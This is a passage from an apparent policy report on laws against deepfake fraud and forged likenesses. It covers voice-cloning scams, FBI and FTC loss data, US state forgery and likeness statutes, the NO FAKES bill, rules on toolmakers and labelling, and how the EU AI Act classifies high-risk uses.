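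If the definition's purpose is to protect people from unwanted mass calling, it was too broad on the FCC's reading and has been too narrow on the Supreme Court's. The problem is that Congress described a technique, random dialing, which was a good sign of mass calling in 1991 but became a bad one when marketers acquired databases. The phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" in the same sentence of the Act has aged better because it describes what the person answering the phone hears, however the caller produces it. The Court pointed out in *Duguid* that its decision left the restriction on such voices in place.

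The loss of the autodialer rule matters most for texts, because the other restriction covers voices and texts usually have none. Howard's appeal did not include an autodialer claim, and such a claim would probably have failed if the Republican National Committee was texting from a list of voters. The FCC's August 2024 proposal had the same weakness, because for text messages it would have required disclosures about AI-generated content only when they were sent with an autodialer.

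## Fraud and commercial uses outside the lists

The laws on election ads, intimate images and automated calls leave out most of the ways people make money from a forged face or voice. Criminals use deepfakes in investment advertisements, in calls from a supposed relative in trouble and in video meetings with a fake boss, and some sellers use them to fake endorsements. Almost all of this was illegal long before AI, but victims usually lack a defendant they can find or a company with a duty to stop the fraud.

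### Four ways to make money from a forgery

In 2025 Deborah Friesen of Acton, Ontario, saw an online advertisement in which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, seemed to recommend a trading platform. She invested and lost $13,000. A man then began calling her every day, chatting for an hour at a time before he asked for any money, and she lost another $70,000, according to CP24's *‘I couldn’t stop crying’* (2026). The deepfake led directly only to the first loss, and no deepfake law would have affected the months of phone calls that led to the second.

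Toronto Life's *An Ontario senior lost $900,000 in a crypto scam* reports that Judy Skene, an 86-year-old in Sault Ste. Marie, lost more than $900,000 after seeing a forgery of Carney promote a cryptocurrency platform on Facebook. By March 2026 such forgeries were common enough that the Canadian Competition Bureau issued a national warning, *Watch out for AI-generated government impersonators* (2026).

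Other criminals imitate someone the victim loves. Jennifer DeStefano of Arizona told a US Senate subcommittee in June 2023 that she got a phone call in which she heard what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter sobbing, and then a man demanded a $1 million ransom. He had lowered his demand to $50,000 by the time she learned that her daughter was safe. She paid nothing, and nobody appears to have proved that software produced the voice. Such proof is often missing because few people record unexpected calls.

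The British multinational that lost $25.6 million in Ferraro's account was Arup, an engineering firm. The employee in Hong Kong at first suspected that the message about a secret transaction was a scam, but stopped doubting it after seeing familiar faces on the video call in early 2024.

False endorsements range from fraud to ordinary commerce. In October 2023 the actor Tom Hanks warned his followers about an advertisement for a dental plan that used an AI version of him. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, said that anonymous clients had hired them to record scripts, supposedly for research or internal tests, and that a company called Lovo then sold clones of their voices under invented names. Lovo's customers may have received the voices they paid for, but the actors lost control of their voices and may have lost future work.

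### What the official loss figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), a summary of complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, records 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams account for $632 million of those losses. Business email compromise, the category for frauds like the one on Arup, accounts for $30 million from 135 complaints. A single theft as large as Arup's would make up most of that total. "Distress" calls from supposed relatives account for just over $5 million.

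The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI, even without evidence that the criminal used it. Some of the $632 million may therefore come from people who invested in fake "AI trading" schemes that were run without AI. The count probably also misses many scams that did use AI, since a victim who never suspected a cloned voice won't mention one.

AI-related complaints account for about 7 percent of the $8.6 billion that people reported losing to investment scams. The FBI treats this small share as a sign that many victims don't realise how much AI the scammers used. That is plausible, but the share would also be small if most of these scams involved no AI.

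The FTC reported in June 2026 that people lost $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, out of about $16 billion lost to all fraud. Its announcement gives no figure for AI. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) compares 2025 with 2020. Voice cloning and deepfakes became cheap over that period, but much else about online fraud also changed. The FBI and FTC totals can't be added together because some victims report to both.

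No official figure shows how much money deepfakes have cost their victims. The FBI's figure comes closest, and its breakdown suggests that most of the money is lost to investment scams. Family-emergency calls have received far more public attention than their $5 million in losses would suggest, though that figure doesn't measure the terror they cause parents.

### What general law forbids, and who can use it

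Federal wire fraud has three main elements: a scheme to get money or property through materially false statements, an intent to defraud, and an interstate or foreign electronic communication. It applies regardless of the medium, the date or whose face appears. DeStefano's caller could be guilty even though she paid nothing, because the offence doesn't require a loss. Canada's fraud offence is similarly broad and covers "deceit, falsehood or other fraudulent means". On paper, these laws cover Friesen's, Skene's and Arup's losses more completely than any deepfake statute covers an election.

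But only prosecutors can bring a wire fraud charge. Victims can sue for fraud under state law, but they need a name and address for the complaint, and Friesen's caller disappeared from WhatsApp.

Identity theft law adds a second charge. The federal statute forbids using another person's "means of identification" to commit a crime, and defines the term to include a "voice print" as well as names and fingerprints. It is debatable whether a cloned voice is a voice print, but prosecutors rarely need to settle this, because a scammer who imitates a finance director will normally use the director's name too. A related offence adds two years in prison for identity theft committed during certain other crimes, including wire fraud. In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court limited this offence to cases where the misuse of identity is at the crux of the crime. Impersonating a chief financial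 officer on a video call would easily meet that test, though doctoring an invoice might not.

Consumer protection law helps buyers more. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices. Only the FTC can enforce it, but nearly every state has a similar law that lets consumers sue. Someone who bought the dental plan because of Tom Hanks could sue the seller under one of these state laws.

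Hanks himself would rely on the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their face, voice or name. The leading case on imitated voices is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). After Bette Midler declined to sing in a Ford commercial, Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backup singers to sound like her. The Ninth Circuit held that deliberately imitating a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product is unlawful in California. The court's reasoning didn't depend on how the voice was imitated, so it should also cover an AI clone. Celebrities can also sue over false endorsements under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute.

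The right of publicity also has gaps. It has no general federal version, and states differ on whether it protects voices and whether the person must be famous. *Midler* concerned a well-known professional singer, which DeStefano's daughter is not. The right also normally covers only uses in advertising or trade. A criminal who clones a teenager's voice to extort money from her mother isn't selling anything, so the girl would need another claim.

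The case against Lovo shows that the right of publicity can support a claim against a toolmaker. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed two voice actors' trademark claims but let them proceed with claims under the state's publicity and consumer protection statutes and for breach of contract. Neither actor was famous, but New York's publicity statute doesn't require fame. Lovo, however, had allegedly sold the clones itself, under its own labels. A company that only provides software, and whose customers upload other people's voices, has a much better defence under the same law.

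### Toolmakers, platforms and payment firms

A fraud victim who can't find the criminal has to try to recover the money from a company that provided the tool, ran the advertisement or processed the payment.

A fraud victim has little legal recourse against a toolmaker that didn't intend the fraud to succeed. None of the general laws described above requires a voice-cloning company to check that the person whose voice a customer uploads has consented to the cloning.

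Section 230 gives platforms less protection against claims over advertisements than the election cases might suggest. In *Calise v. Meta Platforms* (2024), Facebook users sued Meta over scam advertisements. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 blocked their negligence claim but not their claim that Meta had broken a promise in its terms of service to act against harmful conduct. The same year, a federal judge in California let the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest continue his suit against Meta over scam advertisements that used his likeness, because Meta's advertising tools might have helped create them.

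Section 230 also has an exception for intellectual property. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, decided in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that this exception includes state publicity rights. Karen Hepp, a television presenter, could therefore sue Facebook over a dating advertisement that used her photograph. The Ninth Circuit reads the exception as covering only federal intellectual property. Under *Hepp*, a celebrity whose face appears in a scam advertisement has a better claim against the platform than someone who lost money to the scam.

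Some Canadian evidence suggests that platforms could remove more of these advertisements than they do. In *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams Using AI*, Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues (2025) found more than 40 Facebook pages running AI-generated advertisements disguised as news during the 2025 election campaign, even though Meta blocks news in Canada. A follow-up, *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites*, reports that Meta had taken down 41 percent of the fraudulent pages by the morning of April 24 and 55 percent by that evening, but slightly altered deepfakes of Carney kept reappearing.

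In the same follow-up, a small vision model that runs on a home computer recognised political content in 94 percent of the advertisements. That result is useful, but it doesn't show how many honest political advertisements the model would also have flagged, which a platform would worry about. The scammers also hid from reviewers by setting several websites to show the fake news only to visitors with Canadian internet addresses.

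A payment firm is the only company in the chain that can sometimes stop the loss after the victim has been fooled. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team asked banks to freeze transfers in 3,900 incidents, and it reports that they froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58 percent. These cases were reported quickly enough to be worth trying, so the rate for all victims must be much lower.

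When money lost to fraud can't be recovered, American law mostly leaves the loss with the customer. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers, those that somebody else initiates without permission. A grandmother who sends the money herself because she believes her grandson is in jail has authorised the payment, so the limit does not protect her. The Act also excludes most bank wires.

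Since October 2024, Britain has instead required payment firms to reimburse most consumers whom criminals trick into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost. The duty applies whether the criminal used a cloned voice, an actor or a typed message, and it falls on companies that a regulator can find. It excludes international payments, and it wouldn't have helped Arup, which is too large to qualify and sent its money from Hong Kong. But it does more for the typical victim of voice-cloning fraud than any of the American deepfake statutes.

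### The FTC's impersonation rule

In 2024 the FTC adopted the *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*. The rule forbids falsely posing as a government body, a business, or one of their officials or agents, and falsely claiming their endorsement. It applies whether or not the scammer uses AI, so it covers stolen letterhead as well as voice clones.

All this was already deceptive under section 5, so the purpose of the rule was to help the FTC recover money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court had ruled that the agency could not use its main route into federal court to obtain refunds for consumers. When someone breaks a specific rule, the agency can use another route to seek refunds and civil penalties.

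The rule's wording produces some odd results. "Government" includes federal, state, local and tribal bodies, so the rule covers a false endorsement by an American governor but probably not one by the Canadian prime minister. The finance director impersonated at Arup would count as a business official, but the rule applies only to lies likely to affect someone's conduct regarding goods or services, and an internal bank transfer doesn't clearly meet that condition. The rule doesn't cover the impersonation of DeStefano's daughter or Tom Hanks, because neither is a business or a public official.

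The FTC proposed to fill that gap as soon as it adopted the rule. A second notice, also titled *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), would have banned impersonating individuals. It would also have made companies, including toolmakers, liable for supplying goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, someone would use for illegal impersonation.

The FTC's hearing notice of December 2024 records that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments, and the Software & Information Industry Association both supported covering individuals. Their objections concerned suppliers, as did those of the other trade groups and think tanks that asked for a hearing. The Consumer Technology Association argued that the proposal might force companies to police how customers used their products and might discourage new ones. The Abundance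 Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, said that the offence requires a supplier to pass on a false statement and that the FTC had not identified any supplier that had done so.

The FTC dropped the supplier provision "at this time" and held a hearing on the rest on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of president. In EPIC's *Consumer Advocates Written Testimony* (2025), consumer groups backed the ban on impersonating individuals. The advertising watchdog TINA.org also spoke at the hearing. Its *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments* lists the practices it had reported to the agency, including fake celebrity promotions and companies that steal people's pictures to sell imitation products.

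The FTC does not appear to have adopted the extension or formally withdrawn it by early December 2026. Its *Regulatory Agenda*, published in August 2026, lists the impersonation rule among current rulemakings without naming the amendment. The agency is generally moving away from new rules. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) describes the FTC as a "cop on the beat" and blames the previous administration for "overactive rulemaking". It also mentions that the impersonation rule came up when the White House budget office asked the public which regulations to scrap or replace.

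On September 24, however, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on changing the rule to address platforms' role in promoting impersonation scams. *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Rule to Crack Down on Platform Facilitation* (McDermott, 2026) describes the question as whether to put new requirements on platforms whose advertising systems help the scams reach consumers. A final rule could be years away, but the request suggests that the agency now sees advertising systems as a better target than voice-cloning tools.

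According to the FTC, the missing extension makes very little difference to what is legal. When it proposed the two additions, the agency wrote that section 5 already prohibited the deceptive impersonation of individuals, and that the change "would not change the state of law". The omission therefore weakens the FTC's remedies rather than the law's coverage, since the agency finds it harder to recover money from someone who poses as a grandson than from someone who poses as a bank.

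The rule's record with banks and agencies is modest in any case. By June 2026 the FTC had brought a dozen cases under it. Newsroom America's *FTC Removes 19 Imposter Websites and Secures Over $80 Million* (2026) reports that by late October the agency had obtained more than $80 million for consumers and removed 19 websites that imitated it. People reported losing about $1.9 billion to government and business impersonators in 2025 alone. The defendants the FTC names are mostly companies that an American court can easily reach, such as sellers of tax help, debt relief and health insurance, and its case summaries mention no deepfakes.

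Bills in Congress would go further. The AI Scam Prevention Act would forbid replicating anyone's voice or image with intent to defraud, and the U.S. Senate's *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026* (2026) would create a crime of digital impersonation fraud. Both would mainly forbid conduct that is already fraud. A third bill, listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), current to August, would require checks on advertisers' identity, which general law does not.

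### One cloned voice in seven settings

Suppose somebody clones the voice of a Colorado state senator who is running for re-election. In the first version, the voice confesses to taking a bribe in an unlabelled advertisement. In other versions, an automated call or a voice note carries the same confession 200 days before the vote. The middle column of the table covers Colorado's election law and the federal rules on intimate images and automated calls.

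| Use of the senator's cloned voice | AI-specific rule | General law |
|---|---|---|
| Attack ad, 20 days before the vote | Colorado's election law, which requires a label | Defamation |
| The same ad, 200 days before | None | Defamation |
| Automated call to cellphones | The 1991 limits on artificial voices, as the FCC applies them to AI | Defamation; caller ID law if the caller fakes the number to do harm |
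| Voice note in a messaging app | None | Defamation |
| Advertisement for a food supplement | None | FTC Act and impersonation rule; state consumer law; publicity rights |
| App message asking an aide for a bank transfer | None | Wire fraud; identity theft |
| Sexual recording | None, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act excludes sound | Defamation if listeners believe it; perhaps harassment |

No AI rule covers the supplement advertisement or the bank transfer, but more general law applies to them than to the other cases. Buyers of the supplement can sue the seller under state consumer law, the senator can sue over the use of the voice, and the FTC can use its impersonation rule because a state senator is a government official. If the advertiser had cloned a television doctor's voice instead, the FTC could not use that rule but could still use section 5. For the bank transfer, the aide or the senator's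 office could sue the caller for fraud if they found him or her. A new AI offence would help them only if it made the caller easier to find or gave a company some duty to prevent the loss.

The political versions depend much more on the AI rule. In a defamation suit over the false confession, the senator could probably meet the demanding standard for public officials, but probably not before the vote. The standard could be met because a forger knows that the confession is false. If the cloned voice announced a popular policy that the senator opposes, there might be no defamation, since the lie may not harm the senator's reputation. Publicity rights wouldn't help either, because a political message isn't selling anything.

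The sexual recording comes closest to a true coverage gap, especially if its maker labels it as AI-generated. The label would defeat a defamation claim because nobody would take the recording as fact about the senator. The senator could sue for emotional distress, but in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) the Supreme Court barred public figures from winning such claims over a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact, made knowingly or recklessly. A harassment charge would depend on whether the maker sent the recording to the senator or only posted it for others to hear. A broader forgery offence, like those some states have passed, might cover the recording if the offence extends to audio.

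## Broader rules on forged likenesses and the tools that make them

Some lawmakers have written rules that aren't limited to listed settings. These rules make it a crime to pass off a forged likeness with bad intent, give people a likeness right (legal control over the use of their own face, voice or name), put duties on toolmakers, or require labels on synthetic media wherever it appears. All four approaches cover conduct that the lists miss, but they help fraud victims less than their sponsors suggest.

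### Forgery offences defined by intent

Pennsylvania's ordinary forgery law, which dates from 1972, punishes people who alter or fake a "writing" with intent to defraud or injure. In July 2025, the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Act 35* (2025) extended the idea to faces and voices. A person commits digital forgery under the act by creating a "forged digital likeness" and distributing it as genuine "with intent to defraud or injure anyone". The likeness can be a picture or an audio recording. It must closely resemble an identifiable person, lack that person's consent, and be likely to deceive a reasonable person. The definition does not refer to elections, nudity or automated calls.

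This covers the cloned-voice sexual recording that the TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves out, if its maker passes it off as real and means to hurt the person imitated. The Pennsylvania law gives a defence to anyone who took reasonable steps to warn the audience, such as labelling the recording as AI-generated.

Digital forgery in Pennsylvania is a third-degree felony when it is part of a scheme to defraud, coerce or steal, and a misdemeanor otherwise. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Shapiro Signs New Digital Forgery Law, Protecting Pennsylvanians from AI Scams* describes the offence as a third-degree felony, which is true only in the first case.

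The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 1205* (2025), in force since July 27, 2025, forbids knowingly distributing a forged likeness as genuine with intent to "defraud, harass, threaten, or intimidate another or for any other unlawful purpose". The bill as introduced, *HB 1205*, also listed an intent to humiliate, but the enacted law doesn't. Someone who shares a forged picture of a colleague purely to embarrass her could therefore argue that he broke no law, and prosecutors would have to show that he was harassing her. The forgery must also be "indistinguishable" from a genuine picture or recording, which is a stricter test than Pennsylvania's.

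BakerHostetler's *Washington State Broadly Criminalizes All Malicious Deepfakes Expanding on Existing Deepfake Regulation* (2025) calls Washington's law the first American law to cover all malicious deepfakes, though New Hampshire and New Jersey arguably acted earlier. New Hampshire's offence took effect on January 1, 2025, and New Jersey's governor signed a broad law two weeks before Washington's did.

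The New Jersey Legislature made it a crime to create deceptive audio or visual media to further "any crime or offense". That general phrase comes before a list of examples introduced by "including, but not limited to". This order should make the law harder to narrow than the obstruction statute in *Fischer*, where the general words came after the list. The New Jersey offence is complete once someone makes the fake for a criminal purpose, so police don't have to wait for its release. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $30,000 fine, according to StateScoop's *New Jersey passes law criminalizing deepfakes*. Because the offence depends on another crime, it can add a charge to conduct that another law already forbids, but it can't fill a gap in the criminal law.

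New Hampshire's offence of *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes* (2024) requires that the maker intend to embarrass, harass, defame, extort or otherwise harm the person depicted. It may therefore not cover a swindler who clones a grandson's voice to get money from his grandmother, because the swindler may have no wish to hurt the grandson. A prosecutor could reply that any such use damages the grandson's reputation, but that argument is weak if he is quickly cleared. Akin Gump's *New Hampshire Imposes New Regulations on AI and Criminalizes Deepfakes* (2024) explains that the law exempts satire, parody and third parties that broadcast a deepfake in a news report.

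The Pennsylvania and Washington laws leave two gaps that matter for scams. Both apply only to forgeries of an identifiable real person, so neither covers a caller who uses an invented voice to pose as a bank's fraud investigator. Both also refer to an audio *recording*, which a voice changer used on a live phone call may not produce. A finance director's forged face on a live video call would still count as a visual representation.

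These offences therefore add most where the forger wants to hurt somebody and isn't after money, since general fraud law already covers the scams.

### A property right in a face or voice

Under a likeness right, by contrast, the person imitated can sue without waiting for a prosecutor and usually without proving an intent to harm. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 added voices, including simulated ones, to the state's existing protection for names and faces. It made people liable for publishing someone's voice or likeness when they know that the person didn't authorise it. The enacted right belongs to every individual, although Guo, in *States are racing ahead of Congress to regulate deepfakes*, had described the proposal as a ban on impersonating musicians and singers.

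Haynes Boone's *As Deepfakes Proliferate Legal Protections Struggle to Keep Pace* (2025) lists California, Illinois, Montana and New York alongside Tennessee as states that passed digital-replica laws in 2024 and 2025. Some of these laws regulate only the contracts under which performers license a replica. Washington went further in 2026 by amending its personality rights law to protect everyone against forged digital likenesses, regardless of fame, home state or the commercial value of their identity, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Washington State Enacts Broad Deepfake Personality Rights Law*. Cooley's *Washington State Expands Personality Rights Law to Cover AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the minimum award doubled to $3,000 and that victims of a forgery can also recover for suffering and humiliation. Recovery for suffering and humiliation matters to private individuals because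 they rarely lose income when somebody copies their face.

Denmark's government proposed something similar in 2025 as an amendment to copyright law. Its draft would let people object when others share realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice without consent, and the protection would last for 50 years after death. Satire and parody would be exempt unless they amounted to seriously harmful misinformation. The proposed start date was March 31, 2026.

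The main federal proposal in the United States is the Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved unanimously on June 18, 2026. The bill covers a "digital replica", meaning a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual's voice or appearance. Anyone who made such a replica available to the public without authorisation would owe at least $5,000 per work, or $25,000 if the defendant is a company. Labelling the replica as AI-generated would be no defence, whereas under most election statutes a label makes the forgery lawful.

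Platforms would have to remove a replica after a valid notice, and social media sites would also have to block later uploads that match its digital fingerprint. The bill would count as intellectual property law, so Section 230 would not apply to it. This would settle the disagreement between the Third and Ninth Circuits for these claims.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, presents it as a tool against online scams, and it would help with some. If a forged Mark Carney promoted a trading platform on Facebook, Carney could demand the advertisement's removal and sue whoever posted it. He could also get a subpoena from a court clerk, without a judge's approval, ordering the platform to disclose what it knew about that person. But the investor who lost her savings couldn't sue under the bill, because the right belongs to the person imitated, to parents acting for a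 child, and in some cases to a recording artist's label. A fingerprint also wouldn't necessarily stop the slightly altered copies that kept reappearing in Canada.

The bill does even less about private calls. Liability depends on public display, distribution or communication, so the bill probably doesn't cover a cloned voice used to call one grandmother or one finance employee.

### Whether a broad likeness right restricts too much speech

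On September 30, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for it in committee, objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he was concerned about satire from sites such as The Onion and the AI-generated images that President Trump shares. Chris Coons, the other lead sponsor, answered that the bill was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". The committee's vote had been unanimous, but Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt all raised First Amendment concerns at the June meeting, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*.

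The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill outright. Writing for the group, Mullin (2026) argues in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that the bill would make lawful commentary easier to suppress. Trendacosta (2026) adds in *Tell Congress* that it would create another layer of censorship instead of addressing the privacy harms that replicas cause.

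The drafters reply that they excluded protected speech. The bill exempts news, documentaries, biographical works, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses, unless the replica depicts sexually explicit conduct. Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* also points to a new counter-notice procedure that lets uploaders contest a removal.

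The exclusions largely address the worry that satirists would lose in court, but they do less to prevent removals. A platform has to decide within days whether a video is "bona fide" satire, and it risks damages only if it leaves the video up. The counter-notice procedure also makes restoring a video harder than removing one. A person requesting removal signs a notice, electronically if they like, stating a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and that no exclusion applies. An uploader who contests the removal must give up anonymity and provide a physical signature witnessed in person by a notary, a statement under penalty of perjury and an explanation of the legal defence. The platform must then wait at least 14 days before restoring the video if it wants to keep its legal protection. A platform that removed a satirical video on October 20 could not restore it before an election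 on November 3 without losing that protection.

Unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the bill would penalize abuse of its notice process. The penalty for a knowingly false notice would be at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exclusions in good faith would count as a knowing falsehood. This should deter studios and politicians who have lawyers and stand to lose money. But the same penalty would apply to counter-notices, where it could frighten an amateur satirist more than it would a studio.

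Guo makes a more general case for laws about specific uses. People may lawfully paste a friend's face onto a joke picture or record an impression of a celebrity, and a broad ban on doing the same with AI would restrict a lot of harmless speech. Laws limited to pornography or political advertising leave more room for context. This is a fair argument against a right with no exceptions, but it is weaker against NO FAKES, whose exclusions are meant to account for context. It also doesn't explain what a voice actor should do when a company sells a clone of her voice in a setting the narrower laws don't cover.

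### Duties on toolmakers

Tennessee's ELVIS Act also allows suits against anyone who makes available a tool "the primary purpose or function of which" is producing a person's likeness or voice without authorisation. This provision aims directly to close the toolmaker gap, because the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the company wanted a particular customer to commit a crime. But the word "primary" limits its reach. The provision easily covers a site that offers ready-made clones of famous singers, but a voice-cloning service that sells mostly to audiobook publishers has a different primary purpose, even if thousands of its customers are scammers.

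The NO FAKES bill would apply more narrowly, to products primarily designed to replicate "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without authorisation, products with little other commercial use, and products marketed for that purpose. It would protect all other toolmakers, even from claims that they indirectly helped an infringer. A cloning service that accepts any voice a customer uploads would normally be protected because it isn't designed around a specific person. An app that undresses whoever appears in a photograph might be protected for the same reason.

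Pennsylvania exempts the "provider or developer of any technology used in the creation" of a forgery. Washington's criminal law protects online services and phone companies only from liability for content that someone else provided. A company that offers an image generator could have trouble relying on that protection, since its generator makes the picture, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the company knew of the forgery and had one of the intentions listed in the law.

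Bans on undressing software avoid some of these problems by specifying what the tool does. Minnesota's nudify ban, which xAI is challenging, applies no matter whose photograph a user supplies. In February 2025, the British government introduced a bill that would criminalise making, possessing or supplying image generators made or adapted to produce child abuse images. In December 2025, it announced that it would also ban nudification tools.

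Laws of this kind are partly capability-based, because they cover software for what it can do, even if no one has misused it yet. They work best for software with a single, harmful function. A general image editor can also undress people in photos if its developer hasn't blocked such requests, so a ban on every product capable of doing this would cover ordinary photo software, much as the FCC's reading of "capacity" once covered every smartphone. A more workable rule would require developers of general tools to take reasonable steps to prevent such images, but regulators would then have to decide how many failures are reasonable.

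### Labels that apply in every setting

China has gone furthest in regulating the technology directly. Its deep synthesis rules, in force since January 10, 2023, require services to verify users' identities and label synthetic media that could confuse the public. Services that let users edit faces or voices must prompt them to notify the person whose face or voice is being edited and get that person's separate consent. Since September 1, 2025, further measures have required AI-generated content to carry a label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata, which platforms must check for. Users can ask for a version without the visible or audible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

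Identity checks help find the person responsible for a deepfake, a problem that American deepfake laws mostly don't address. They also let the state identify anonymous critics, so a democracy could reasonably reject them. And they don't help against someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form, and requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date, but the European Commission later proposed giving providers more time to meet the marking requirement for generators already on the market.

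Article 50 isn't limited to a list of settings, but its duties have conditions and exceptions. The disclosure duty excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity, which probably describes most of those who forge pictures of classmates or former partners. The marking duty exempts tools that only assist with standard editing. A swindler won't add a visible label. An embedded machine-readable mark could help a platform or bank detect the fake if the mark survives copying, but someone listening to a cloned voice on the phone couldn't hear it.

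### How the approaches handle hard cases

The table compares Pennsylvania's offence, the committee's version of the NO FAKES bill and Article 50.

| Case | Pennsylvania | NO FAKES bill | EU Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic satire of a politician | No crime without intent to defraud or injure | Excluded if "bona fide" | Light disclosure |
| Film biography with a recreated face | No crime without such intent | Excluded unless it seems to be authentic footage | Light disclosure |
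| Actor who agreed to the replica | Not covered | Allowed under a valid licence | Disclosure still required |
| General image editor that a customer misuses | Developer exempt | Developer protected; customer liable if the fake is public | Developer must mark output |
| Cloned voice in a private scam call | Covered if recorded | Probably not covered | Tool must mark output |

The film biography is a harder case than the table suggests. The NO FAKES bill allows "some degree of fictionalization", but a filmmaker loses the exclusion if the replica creates a false impression that the person took part in an authentic recording. A more convincing replica carries more risk, particularly in clips that circulate without the opening credits. A disclaimer isn't a defence under the bill, though a court could treat one as evidence that viewers weren't misled. Heirs could bring the claim for at least ten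 years after the subject's death, and for up to 70 if they kept using the likeness commercially and renewed the right.

How these rules treat an actor who consents depends largely on what the consent covers. Under the NO FAKES bill, a licence must be in writing, describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and last no more than ten years, unless a union agreement governs it. The voice actors in the Lovo case, who say that clients told them the recordings were for research, would benefit from that rule. Pennsylvania requires only consent, so its forgery offence does not cover a fraudulent investment advertisement if the performer knowingly agreed to the use of his face in it. The ordinary fraud laws would still apply to everyone involved.

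### What a prosecution would prove

Most of these laws date from 2025 or 2026, so their wording is better evidence of what they cover than any decided cases. The Lovo suit, the clearest example of a likeness claim over cloned voices, relies on New York's older publicity and consumer laws, so it provides little evidence about the newer ones.

Even a conviction for digital forgery would not necessarily show that the new offence was needed. If Pennsylvania convicted a local man who cloned a grandson's voice and collected the cash in person, prosecutors could also have charged him with theft. The case would show only that the new offence covers his conduct. A conviction where the fraud charge had failed would be stronger evidence of need. So would a judgment against a toolmaker under the ELVIS Act, because older law rarely holds toolmakers liable.

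## Lists of high-risk uses in general AI laws

The European Union's AI Act and Colorado's AI Act of 2024 cover AI in general, but they too attach most of their duties to a list of uses. The listed uses are mostly decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a visa. Neither list includes impersonating somebody for money.

### How the EU Act sorts AI systems

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans a short list of practices. A longer list names high-risk uses, which are lawful but need extra safeguards. Some other systems are subject only to disclosure rules, such as the requirement to label deepfakes, and the Act does not regulate the rest.

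*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, a student paper (Fry, 2025), lists the eight bans that Article 5 originally contained. They include bans on social scoring, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping, and predicting from a profile alone whether someone will commit a crime. Like the offences in deepfake statutes, many of the bans have several elements. Manipulative techniques are banned only if they cause "significant harm", and police may still use live facial recognition in public to find a missing person or prevent a terrorist attack.

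An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Otherwise, it is high-risk if its use appears in Annex III. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the annex's current text, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The entries within each area are narrow. For example, the list includes pricing life and health insurance but not car insurance, and the entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

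The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has most of the duties. It must manage foreseeable risks, complete a conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and register the system in an EU database before selling it.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four limited jobs: performing a narrow procedural task, improving finished human work, spotting patterns in past decisions, or preparing for an assessment. Software that puts job applications into a standard format could qualify, but software that ranks the applicants almost certainly couldn't, because it influences the outcome and probably profiles them. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasons and register the system, but no authority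 has to agree before the product goes on sale.

Most entries in Annex III begin with the words "AI systems intended to be used". The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its *provider* intends, as described in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside that purpose. Under the election entry, a tool sold to campaigns for swaying voters with attack ads is high-risk, but a general video generator that can make the same ads need not be, if its provider has consistently excluded campaign use.

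### Why a general-purpose model fits badly

The definition works well for credit-scoring software, which has one use. Suppose instead that a company sells a chatbot for all kinds of office work, and a retailer uses it to rank job applicants. Ranking applicants is on the list, so the classification depends on whether the chatbot's provider intended that use.

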